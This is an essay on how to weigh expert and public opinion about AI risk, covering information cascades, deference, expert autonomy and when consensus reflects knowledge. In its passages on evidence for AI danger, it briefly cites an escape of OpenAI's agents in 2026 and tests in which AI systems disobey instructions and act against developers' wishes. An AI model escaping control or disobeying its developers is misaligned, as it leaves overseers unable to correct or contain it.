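The first person has only their own evidence, so they follow it. If the second person's evidence agrees with the first verdict, they repeat that verdict. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence balance, so the second person follows their own and gives the opposite verdict. The others can therefore work out what evidence the first two people had.

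Now suppose the first two people both say "dangerous", but the third person's evidence points to "safe". The third person has one piece of evidence against two equally good ones, so they should say "dangerous" too. They would have said the same if their own evidence had pointed to "dangerous", so the fourth person learns nothing from their verdict and faces the same choice, as does everyone after that.

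Each piece of private evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. Ten matching verdicts in a cascade contain only the first two people's evidence, while ten independent verdicts contain everyone's. Starting from even odds, the results are

- in a cascade, (0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 5.4, a probability of about 84%
- with independent verdicts, (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800, a probability of about 99.98%

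A listener who mistook the cascade for ten independent judgments would estimate the chance of error at about 1 in 4,800, when it is really about 1 in 6.

Copying is reasonable for each person in this example because it makes them more likely to be right. A person who ignores everyone else is right 70% of the time, while the third person is right 78% of the time and someone far down the line about 84% of the time. But copying also keeps the public from learning nearly everything the later people knew. If 101 people had each reported only what their own evidence pointed to, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

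Cascades are also easy to overturn. If an eleventh person reports a "safe" result from a test that is right 90% of the time, that result's likelihood ratio of 9 outweighs the combined 5.4 from all ten verdicts. If the ten verdicts had been independent, the odds would still be more than 500 to 1 in favour of "dangerous" after the same result.

Opinion about AI forms less neatly than this, because people speak in no fixed order and hear arguments as well as verdicts. They can also give probabilities, which reveal more than verdicts do. After two verdicts of "dangerous", the third person would say 93% if their own evidence agreed and 70% if it didn't, so the fourth could work out which way the third person's evidence pointed. But the fourth would have to know how much weight the third gave to the first two verdicts, and people who announce a p(doom) rarely explain that.

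### The case for deferring more

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should defer far more than they do. Lewis thinks you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other person who is equally capable and well informed. Suppose Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak. Beatrice, an equally good judge who has heard all his reasons, is 40% confident. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should average the two and say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because neither has any more reason than the outsider to think Adam is the better judge.

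Adam had already taken the shape of the leaves into account when he arrived at 80%, so using it again to resist Beatrice's opinion would count his own view twice.

Lewis thinks the opinions of people who know more should count for more, just as someone with a sundial should accept the time from an atomic clock. Showing that the experts are biased isn't enough to dismiss them, because the critic may be just as biased and know less. He accepts that lone dissenters are sometimes right, but thinks they are more often wrong. He has the impression that this is true even of people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, but he offers no count.

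*Inadequate Equilibria*, a book Yudkowsky published around the same time, argues against modesty. He thinks someone who understands the incentives in a field can sometimes tell that its experts are likely to be wrong. He also suspects that modesty is popular partly because of self-doubt and anxiety about status, but he says people should discuss an idea on its merits before speculating about why others believe it. That is a good rule, and it applies to his own suspicion, which doesn't show that modesty is mistaken.

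The point about experts' incentives is stronger. Lewis replies that bad incentives rarely make experts worse than amateurs. For example, a drug company wants evidence that its drug works, which is easier to find if the drug works. This reply is less reassuring about AI, because a company can sell a useful system for years without finding out whether its successors will cause an existential catastrophe.

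Even someone who accepts modesty may get little guidance from it about AI. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a PhD student who was researching how to estimate such risks, gives a 5–95% chance that AI will match or surpass people at tasks such as strategic planning and scientific research within 10 to 40 years. It gives a 0.1–95% chance of permanent catastrophe if that happens. Multiplying the two lowest figures and the two highest gives a range from 0.005% to 90%. Lewis would probably not object to such a wide range, since he thinks people should have little confidence in any answer when the experts disagree.

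### Deferring to Yudkowsky

People who worry about AI have argued about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, who by 2022 was publicly treating human extinction from AI as almost certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that this estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He feared that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's pessimism, either directly or from others who had already adopted it. He added that Yudkowsky wasn't asking anyone to do this.

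Garfinkel cited Yudkowsky's past predictions as evidence. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers building such a system after some deep insights, with little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

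Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said a complete list would look better. Three failures in four major predictions would be damning, while three in forty might be a good record. The examples are still relevant because the first was also a confident forecast that a new technology would soon bring disaster.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that people shouldn't judge a thinker who breaks new ground on his predictions, as they would a weather forecaster, since some people have cleaner records only because they never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and then give his general outlook a lot of weight, because he had recognised the problem so early. Garfinkel answered that originality doesn't make someone's probabilities accurate. Both points can be right, because a listener could take Yudkowsky's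 arguments more seriously than anyone else's and still ignore his probability estimate.

They also disagreed about how much the number matters. Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gave an example where the number matters enormously. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it does so in half of them. Shah attributed the 99.99% to Yudkowsky. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, in which case preventing the pandemic would make a lasting difference in one future in 20. A donor choosing between AI and pandemic work would choose differently at 50% than at 95%.

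If most people worried about AI risk had deferred to Yudkowsky, their agreement would be little more evidence than his opinion alone. Garfinkel mentions only anecdotes, so the dispute doesn't establish how many people deferred to him.

### Choosing whom to trust

Anyone who defers to an expert still has to choose one, and that takes some judgement about the subject. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a vastly more powerful bomb is possible. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the secret Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, an outsider has to see that the question is really about physics. Someone who asks whether AI will destroy humanity has to decide whether the question is mainly about computer science, politics or forecasting.

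By 2026 people were having the same argument about AI timelines, or forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. One writer half-seriously considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the chosen forecaster's timeline, since all of them knew more than the writer did. The writer dropped the idea after concluding that no way of deferring is neutral. Choosing between superforecasters and company leaders, for example, means deciding whether to give more weight to past accuracy or inside information.

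The writer also thought that nobody could literally follow the opposite advice, to form your own view. Doing so would mean ignoring every existing forecast and building a model of AI progress from nothing. In practice, people who form their own view study other people's arguments and decide which to accept.

In another exchange, a critic argued that superforecasters' opinions about AI risk should barely affect anyone else's, because they had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and the ones the critic had met seemed to know little about AI. A defender replied that forecasting catastrophe also requires knowledge of regulation and of how quickly new technology spreads, and that nobody has a track record in all of these areas. The defender added that when people can't find a clear expert, they are usually too quick to trust themselves.

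The defender also accused the critic of circular reasoning for using one view of AI to dismiss people who didn't share it. The critic admitted dismissing people this way but denied that it was circular. One good reason to trust people, the critic argued, is that they make sound arguments, and a listener has to judge whether they do. This seems right, but someone who trusts only the experts whose arguments they already accept will rarely learn from an expert that they were wrong.

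*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* suggests a partial solution, which is to give more weight to opinions that differ from those of a person's close associates. Its author would give little weight to a colleague of Yudkowsky's agreeing with him, but would treat a sceptic's concession of an important step in the argument as fairly strong evidence for that step. Barnett's prediction test leads to the same conclusion, since an ally's agreement is much easier to predict than an opponent's.

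### Saying what you would have thought alone

Lewis recognises that modesty can spoil the evidence it relies on. Suppose Beatrice takes his advice and announces that she is 60% confident about the tree. Charlie, who would have said 40% on his own, hears Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60%, and averages the three figures to get 60%. The average of their original views is (80 + 40 + 40) / 3, or about 53%. Charlie's result is too high because Beatrice's 60% already gave Adam's opinion half the weight, so Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times.

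The proposed remedy is to keep two figures. The independent impression is what a person would believe on the arguments alone, and the final belief also takes into account what other people think. Beatrice can report an impression of 40% and a final belief of 60%. Lewis thinks the impression is usually more useful to publish, because others can combine it with their own, while the final belief is the one to act on. Keeping both also lets researchers pursue an unpopular idea while admitting that it is probably wrong, and nobody would discover anything new if everyone only deferred.

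Publishing both impressions and final beliefs could also help people avoid a mistake when judging each other's records. Ngo points out that someone who publishes final beliefs will tend to look more accurate than someone who publishes impressions, even if the other contributes more new ideas. Listeners who follow the better record may then be deferring to someone who was deferring to others.

A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations of how much deference costs a crowd. People take turns to guess a cow's weight, and each combines the average guess so far with an observation of their own:

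guess = D × average so far + (1 − D) × own observation

D is how much they rely on the crowd. The commenter found that the crowd's average approached the true weight more slowly as D increased. The formula indicates roughly how large the effect is for 100 people whose observations are equally accurate and independent. The table shows typical errors as a share of the error in one person's observation.

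| Weight given to the crowd (D) | Error of the crowd's average | Error of the 100th person's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 60% |

When everyone gives the crowd 50% of the weight, each later person gains a lot and the public loses little. When everyone gives it 90%, the first person's observation makes up about two-thirds of the final average, so an early mistake barely fades. The hundredth person is also worse off than at 50%, because the crowd they defer to has learned so little.

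Reporting impressions removes the effect of deference, but not the effect of common sources. If the nurse reads Bostrom's argument and finds it convincing, she can truthfully call her conclusion her own impression, but it is not independent of Bostrom's. By the effective number formula, 100 researchers whose final beliefs have errors with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent people. If reporting impressions lowers the correlation to 0.2, they provide only about as much as five.

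### Experts who don't defer to one another

Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts in particular have a reason to keep their public judgements separate. A patient who wants a second opinion may ask a doctor to ignore the first doctor's diagnosis and consider only the symptoms and test results. The doctor may then report a different diagnosis even if she privately suspects that her colleague is right, because the patient asked for a judgement based on that evidence alone.

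Dellsén therefore distinguishes what experts believe from what they accept when they speak as experts. Their beliefs should take account of all their evidence, including their colleagues' opinions, but their professional judgements should not depend directly on those opinions. They can still learn from colleagues' evidence and arguments. This would help the public and experts in other fields, who need to know how strong a piece of evidence an agreement is, though it wouldn't make any individual expert more accurate.

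Dellsén offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. The proof compares two groups whose members are individually equally likely to accept a claim, and assumes that the groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true. The less autonomous group agrees more often overall, but not when the claim is true, so it must agree more often when the claim is false. Its agreement is therefore less reliable.

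Wright (2024) objects in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that this argument assumes its conclusion by supposing that the groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. If they were instead equally likely to agree on a false claim, the less autonomous group's extra agreement would occur when the claim was true, and that group would be more reliable.

If two experts are each right 70% of the time about a claim that has a 50% chance of being true, and they decide separately, both accept it 29% of the time. In the table's other rows, where their opinions are connected, both accept it 35% of the time.

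| Source of the extra agreement | Both accept if true | Both accept if false | Chance the claim is true when both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because they decide separately | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| Only false claims (Dellsén's assumption) | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| One sometimes copies the other | 55% | 15% | 79% |
| Only true claims | 61% | 9% | 87% |

Wright is correct that a connection between experts doesn't have to make their agreement less reliable. But simple copying does, because it adds as many false agreements as true ones. Dellsén's conclusion therefore holds for simple copying, which is the case people usually worry about, but it depends on how copying works and doesn't follow from the proof's general assumptions about groups.

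Wright also describes how experts could become more reliable when their opinions are connected. Iris and Jill can each rule out some of the alternatives to a theory, but not all of them. Once they explain their reasoning to each other, both can see that the theory is right. Their opinions are now connected, but neither has deferred, because each has judged the other's reasons for herself.

Wright's own argument for autonomy relies on what he calls critical triangulation. A group that examines a claim from a wider range of relevant viewpoints is less likely to accept it by mistake. If Iris accepts a claim on Jill's word, nobody raises the objections that only Iris could have found.

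This argument works only if the experts differ. Ten experts with identical skills who decide separately are, in effect, checking the same evidence ten times. To judge a policy's long-run effect on unemployment, Wright would rather ask a central-bank economist, an experimental economist and a sociologist who works with statistics than three economists from the same central bank. By the same reasoning, a group of AI researchers should gain from adding someone who knows how governments behave in emergencies, as long as that person doesn't just repeat the researchers' estimate.

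Wright cautions that a group can make fewer mistaken agreements without its agreement becoming more reliable. If closer scrutiny halved both correct and mistaken agreements, the experts would agree less often, but their agreement would be no more trustworthy. To make agreement more reliable, scrutiny has to remove a larger share of the mistaken agreements than of the correct ones, as it should if the extra viewpoints are more likely than chance to be right.

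Autonomy can also delay or prevent agreement, as Dellsén concedes, and governments sometimes have to act before experts have finished arguing. Wright notes that expert commissions in Norway and Sweden often report a consensus, which can pressure members to agree because a united report is thought to have more influence. A commission on AI risk could reduce this problem by recording each member's estimate before the first meeting and publishing it beside the final one. Readers could then see how much the members agreed before they could defer to one another.

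## When a consensus is a sign of knowledge

If every member of a commission on AI risk gave the same estimate before the first meeting, they might all know something about the risk, but they might also share a bias, depend on the same companies for money or mean different things by "risk". Philosophers choose between such possibilities by looking for the best explanation. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese and a small hole under the cupboard concludes that there is a mouse, because nothing else explains all three so well. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based*, likewise argues that a consensus probably rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it.

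The rival explanations include luck, shared error and pretence. In the 1950s, a panel of American geneticists had to estimate how much radiation people could safely receive. According to *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (Stegenga, 2014), their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than 1,000, but in their published report they claimed that they did not disagree about fundamental conclusions. They feared that physicists would take over the subject if they appeared divided, and that the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. These fears would have given them reason to appear united however dangerous radiation really was.

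Most of the philosophers discussed here would accept that we should look for the best explanation, but they disagree about what an observer has to check to find it.

### Whether people agree about the same thing

The philosopher Steve Fuller distinguishes essential consensus from accidental consensus. People have an essential consensus when they decide something together, using shared standards of evidence and relevance. They have an accidental consensus when each reaches the same belief alone, for their own reasons. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, gives Fuller's standard example of accidental consensus, a random group of people who answer a survey. They may understand the question differently, and a pollster can change how many of them agree by rewording it. Fuller counts only essential consensus as genuine.

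The researcher and the nurse who both say AI might destroy humanity seem to have an accidental consensus. People with separate reasons are usually better evidence than people who reason alike, just as two barometers that work in different ways are better evidence of air pressure than two identical ones. But separate reasons help only if they support the same claim. Fuller's worry is that the researcher's and the nurse's reasons may support different claims, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

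He also points out that each member of a group can have consistent reasons even when the members' reasons contradict one another. One person might fear AI because it will become far more intelligent than people. Another might think it never will, but that governments will put it in charge of weapons anyway. Both say AI could destroy humanity, but at least one of them is wrong about how. Some respondents to the 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll seem to have held something like the second view.

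Miller agrees that accidental consensus is not a sign of knowledge, but thinks Fuller demands too much uniformity. Physicists, for example, have a consensus about the mathematics of quantum mechanics, its predictions and which experiments test it, although they disagree about what it implies about reality. Similarly, people could have a genuine consensus about AI risk without agreeing on whether machines really have goals. But they would need to agree on what counts as losing control of a machine and what observations would show it was happening.

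Vague wording can hide the lack of such agreement. Miller cites a study of a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo, whose final document left terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations. People with very different aims could then act as if they agreed. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could likewise interpret its wording differently and still appear to agree.

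### Coincidence in a varied group

Aviezer Tucker, another philosopher, thinks knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus if nobody forced people into it, the group is large, and its members are so varied that no shared bias, interest or ideology explains their agreement. Soviet biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt was not a sign of knowledge, because those who withheld it risked being sent to the Gulag.

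Tucker compares variety among the people who agree to the controls in an experiment. If the patients who recover have nothing in common except a drug, the drug probably cured them. If people who agree have nothing in common except knowledge of the facts, that knowledge probably explains why they agree. The size of the group matters because members of a small group can easily share something else by chance. Vridar's *how to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025), a blog post about applying Tucker's test to biblical history, quotes his view that small groups can never be varied enough to exclude hidden biases.

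The philosopher Miriam Solomon had already argued, from the history of science, that varied groups can agree on a mistake because different influences happen to push their members in the same direction. Miller gives the example of stomach ulcers. From the mid-1950s, scientists agreed for about thirty years that excess acid caused them. A prominent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and standard physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies also had little reason to support the bacterial theory, since patients would need one course of antibiotics instead of years of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and then curing himself. He and his colleague Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

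Miller also uses an example from outside science. The leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic questions of doctrine, but they all reject homosexuality. Their differences over doctrine don't make this shared view more likely to be right.

Tucker's reply to Solomon uses probability. Suppose a group has n parts, each with its own bias. Let C stand for consensus, B₁ to Bₙ for the biases and K for shared knowledge. He thinks Solomon has to claim that

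P(C | B₁) × P(C | B₂) × … × P(C | Bₙ) > P(C | K)

If each of five parts had a 70% chance of being led by its bias to the same view, all five would reach it about 17% of the time. With ten parts, that falls to 3%. Coincidence would then explain the agreement better than knowledge does only if people who knew the truth hardly ever agreed on it, which Tucker finds implausible.

Miller answers that people who know the truth may well disagree because of personal rivalries or misunderstandings. He adds that Tucker's product gives the chance of complete agreement, which is low in any large group. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it 99% of the time. Tucker insists that a real consensus among experts has no dissenters. This seems too strict. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but it would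 be strange to conclude that scientists have no consensus about it.

Tucker is right that coincidence becomes less likely as the number of separate biases grows, provided we chose the question before we knew the answers. Suppose five groups answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. The chance that all five give the same answer to any one question is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, so they will all agree on about six of the 100. If we pick out those six questions afterwards, the agreement is no evidence that the answers are right. The religious leaders' shared view is likewise unimpressive once we consider how many other questions they disagree about. AI researchers and the public also disagree about a lot, including whether AI will be good for the country, so their agreement on one danger is less surprising than it looks by itself.

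### Whether good evidence is enough

Miller concludes that an observer has to look at the evidence as well as the people. He proposes three conditions, which a group can meet to varying degrees.

- The members share basic meanings and standards of evidence.
- Several kinds of evidence appear to point the same way, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against the claim.
- The members are socially diverse, for example in their employers, politics and sex.

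He defends the need for diversity with an imaginary case. Suppose scientists agree that breathing other people's cigarette smoke doesn't cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. Then we discover that tobacco companies paid for all of the studies, directly or indirectly. The evidence hasn't changed and still comes from several methods, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

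Stegenga thinks rigorous procedures matter more than diversity. He argues that a group weighing evidence should consider all of it (Inclusivity), judge each piece on several features, such as relevance and freedom from bias (Evidential Complexity), and end with a narrower range of opinions than it started with (Constraint). Diverse members usually help a group find more evidence and judge it more fully. But Stegenga says one person can sometimes consider several points of view, and that too much diversity can make it impossible to narrow the range of opinions.

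His main example is a conference that the Public Health Agency of Canada held in 2006 on whether influenza spreads by touch or over long distances through the air. The participants came from virology, clinical medicine, occupational health and epidemiology. They considered mathematical models, animal experiments and outbreaks on aeroplanes, and still didn't agree. Only randomised trials would have convinced some of the physicians, and such trials would have meant deliberately exposing people to the virus. Inviting a wider range of experts therefore made it harder for the group to take all the evidence into account.

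Stegenga could say that a good procedure would have caught the tobacco companies, because it would include checking who paid for each study. But Miller points out that even the best methods for weighing evidence require judgement, which depends partly on people's backgrounds, and that different methods can lead to different conclusions from the same studies. The answer probably depends on the field. Diversity may add little if a field has strict methods with a good record, but nobody has such a method for estimating the risk of extinction, so it matters more who does the estimating.

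Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, judges whether a consensus rests on knowledge by checking whether the theory is well tested. Observations support such a theory, its predictions come true, it survives attempts to refute it, different kinds of evidence converge on it, and it explains what we see. She argued in 2007 that the theory of human-caused climate change has all five marks, so the consensus on it rests on knowledge. Miller objects that the consensus then gives us no extra reason to believe the theory. If only a minority of scientists accepted it, it would still have the five marks and still be more credible than its rival. This is a fair criticism of Oreskes's account as a theory of consensus. It also gives an undecided person who can follow some of the evidence a reason to spend less time counting experts.

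### Two claims about AI

People who say AI is dangerous may mean that it poses serious risks of some kind or that it poses a substantial risk of human extinction. The philosophers' tests give very different results for these two claims.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, is the closest thing to an official account of what experts agree on. According to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 96 experts produced the 2025 edition, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The contributors included Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor.

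The second edition, published in February 2026, covers deliberate misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Its writers agreed that criminals were already using AI for fraud and cyberattacks. They left open how likely people are to lose control of AI, noting that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the result could be so severe. They judged that the systems of the time weren't yet capable enough to cause it.

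| Condition | Serious risks of some kind | Substantial risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People share meanings and standards of evidence | Partly met | Not met |
| Nobody forced them to agree | Met | Met |
| The group is large | Met | Partly met |
| The group is too varied for a shared bias or interest to explain the agreement | Met | Partly met |
| Several kinds of evidence point the same way | Met | Not met |
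| A rigorous procedure has narrowed the range of opinions | Partly met | Not met |
| The claim has the marks of a well-tested theory | Mostly met | Not met |

"Serious risk" is a vague phrase, but it covers events that people can define and record, such as fraud committed with a cloned voice. Extinction is also easy to define, but the best-known survey question combines it with permanent disempowerment, and researchers' answers change with the wording. People also disagree about what would count as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no method gives a usable probability of extinction, which in effect means that the field has no shared standard for one.

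Coercion explains little of the agreement on either claim. Some company employees have left their names off public letters, apparently because they feared the consequences, but such pressure discourages warnings about AI.

Many people see serious risks of some kind, and they have no obvious motive in common. They include staff at rival companies, academics who study discrimination, and workers who fear for their jobs. Many people also take extinction seriously, but relatively few worked out the case for it. The rest learned it from them, so the group is less varied than it looks. Many of the specialists also share friends and sources of funding. These ties don't explain why Hinton changed his mind, or why employees would support a slowdown that could cost them money, so the agreement on extinction passes this part of Tucker's test to some extent.

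The evidence for serious risks comes from recorded crimes, laboratory tests and accidents, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026. The case for a risk of extinction also draws on several kinds of evidence, such as reasoning about machines' goals, comparisons between species, and tests in which AI systems disobey instructions. But Miller requires the evidence to appear to support one conclusion, and the evidence on extinction doesn't. The long record of false alarms about new technologies and most superforecasters' estimates suggest a much lower risk.

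The adversarial collaboration of 2023 came close to the kind of procedure Stegenga recommends. After weeks of examining each other's evidence, the two sides were still almost as far apart as before. The collaboration satisfied Inclusivity and Evidential Complexity fairly well but failed on Constraint. The International AI Safety Report has done better on misuse, although it lacks much of the evidence that companies hold.

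People who feared AI correctly predicted some steps in the argument that AI threatens extinction: it has improved quickly and has sometimes acted against its developers' wishes. But someone who thinks AI is dangerous only in ordinary ways could have predicted the same events. By Solomon's standard, a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, and neither side has that yet. The extinction claim is also hard to refute, because every year without a catastrophe is compatible with a catastrophe later.

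A more basic problem with using a consensus on extinction as evidence is that none exists. About half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable outcome, and the rest gave less. Miller would call this a consensus only if one of the views were marginal. The claim could still be true. Miller stresses that when agreement does not meet his conditions, we lose one reason to believe the claim, but the arguments for it may still be good.

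### A consensus process for AI

Bommasani argues that nobody has a proper process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy. The International AI Safety Report gathers evidence and records existing agreement rather than forming a new consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on this role. More than 16,000 people from many branches of the field attended NeurIPS in person in 2024. He made this proposal before the United Nations created its own scientific panel on AI.

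His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a committee selects from them based on expertise and a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. The experts settle questions by discussion instead of voting. If they can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, and they can record their dissent. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

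Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS create a permanent working group and a category for policy papers, and hold debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He would begin with technical questions, such as which tests of AI systems are trustworthy and whether the computing power used to train a system is a good criterion for which systems a law should cover.

Choosing NeurIPS raises the same concern as the tobacco example. AI companies provide much of the conference's funding, and their employees attend in large numbers and help run it. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, as they already do when the conference reviews papers. Such rules can stop someone from judging a friend's work, but they are less useful when a large part of the field depends on the same few companies. Miller's diversity condition would require including people with no stake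 in the industry and, for questions about how society would respond to AI, probably people from outside AI research too.

A consensus process is also unlikely to settle the question of extinction. Solomon argues that a consensus conference is useful only when the evidence is sufficient but people haven't yet recognised this, because an earlier one can't reach a justified conclusion and a later one isn't needed. Research on which AI tests are reliable might be at that stage, but research on extinction almost certainly isn't. Bommasani himself mentions the criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement led it to play down extreme possibilities, and says AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If NeurIPS published only what nearly everyone accepted, readers could take its silence about extinction as reassurance.

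### The weight of informed dissent

The best-known sceptics reject the extinction claim for different reasons. LeCun thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to take over. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of AI companies, thinks today's language models are too unreliable to lead to human-level intelligence. He worries a lot about misinformation and misuse, but considers extinction unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

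Each of these objections is aimed at a different step of the usual argument. If each independently had a 30% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 34% (0.7³). These figures are invented, and Marcus's objection might only postpone the danger until someone finds a better method. But they show how several moderately plausible objections can greatly weaken an argument that needs every step. The sceptics' agreement with one another shouldn't add weight to their conclusion, though, because they reach it for different reasons. By Fuller's test, their consensus is as accidental as the one between the researcher and the nurse.

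On Tucker's and Miller's accounts, an observer can set dissent aside when something other than knowledge explains it best, such as money. Meta employed LeCun when he made his best-known dismissals of the danger, but the same explanation doesn't work for Marcus, who has spent years attacking the companies. Miller also describes a stricter test by the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner. They say dissent does more harm than good if it meets four conditions:

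- wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences
- the dissenters' research breaks the established standards of the field
- the dissenters try to avoid risks to producers at the expense of the public
- producers and the public are largely different people

Wrongly dismissing a danger of extinction would certainly have severe consequences. Companies would also bear most of the cost of unnecessary rules, while the public would bear most of the harm from missing ones. But there are no established standards for estimating the risk of extinction, so the sceptics can't have broken them, and this test gives no grounds for dismissing the sceptics.

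A little dissent can make a consensus more convincing. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* discusses a study in which 97.1% of the climate-science abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. If scientists had just followed the majority, we would expect nearly all of them to agree, so unanimity is partly a sign of groupthink. In the paper's example, an observer knows that most of 100 experts accept a theory and thinks there is a 1% chance that the rest would copy them. Without copying, each of the rest has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Support for the theory is strongest when 95 of the 100 accept it. If all 100 do, the support is only about as strong as if 86 did.

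Dellsén's argument doesn't make LeCun's dissent count as support for the extinction claim, because he is comparing overwhelming majorities, and AI researchers are divided roughly in half. But he has also argued that agreement on one claim is better evidence when the same experts disagree about related ones, since people who argue in public are probably not just following each other. Hinton and Bengio disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about extinction, yet all four contributed to the same report on AI's risks. Their disagreement about extinction makes their agreement that some of these risks are serious stronger evidence.

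Agreement between one insider and one outsider is much weaker evidence, at least if somebody chose them because they agree. Suppose half of all researchers and half of all nurses are alarmed about extinction. A randomly chosen researcher and nurse will both be alarmed a quarter of the time, both be unalarmed a quarter of the time, and disagree half the time. A journalist who wants an alarmed pair can always find one, and another can pair LeCun with a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% and write that insiders and outsiders agree there is nothing to fear.

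What a reader can learn from the pair depends on how the journalist found them. Suppose 60% of each group would be alarmed if the danger were large and 40% if it were small. Finding that two people picked at random are both alarmed gives a likelihood ratio of 0.36 / 0.16, or 2.25, which would raise a reader's probability that the danger is large from 10% to 20%. If the journalist kept looking until an alarmed researcher and an alarmed nurse turned up, the search would have succeeded whether the danger was large or small. The ratio is then 1, and the reader's probability should stay at 10%.
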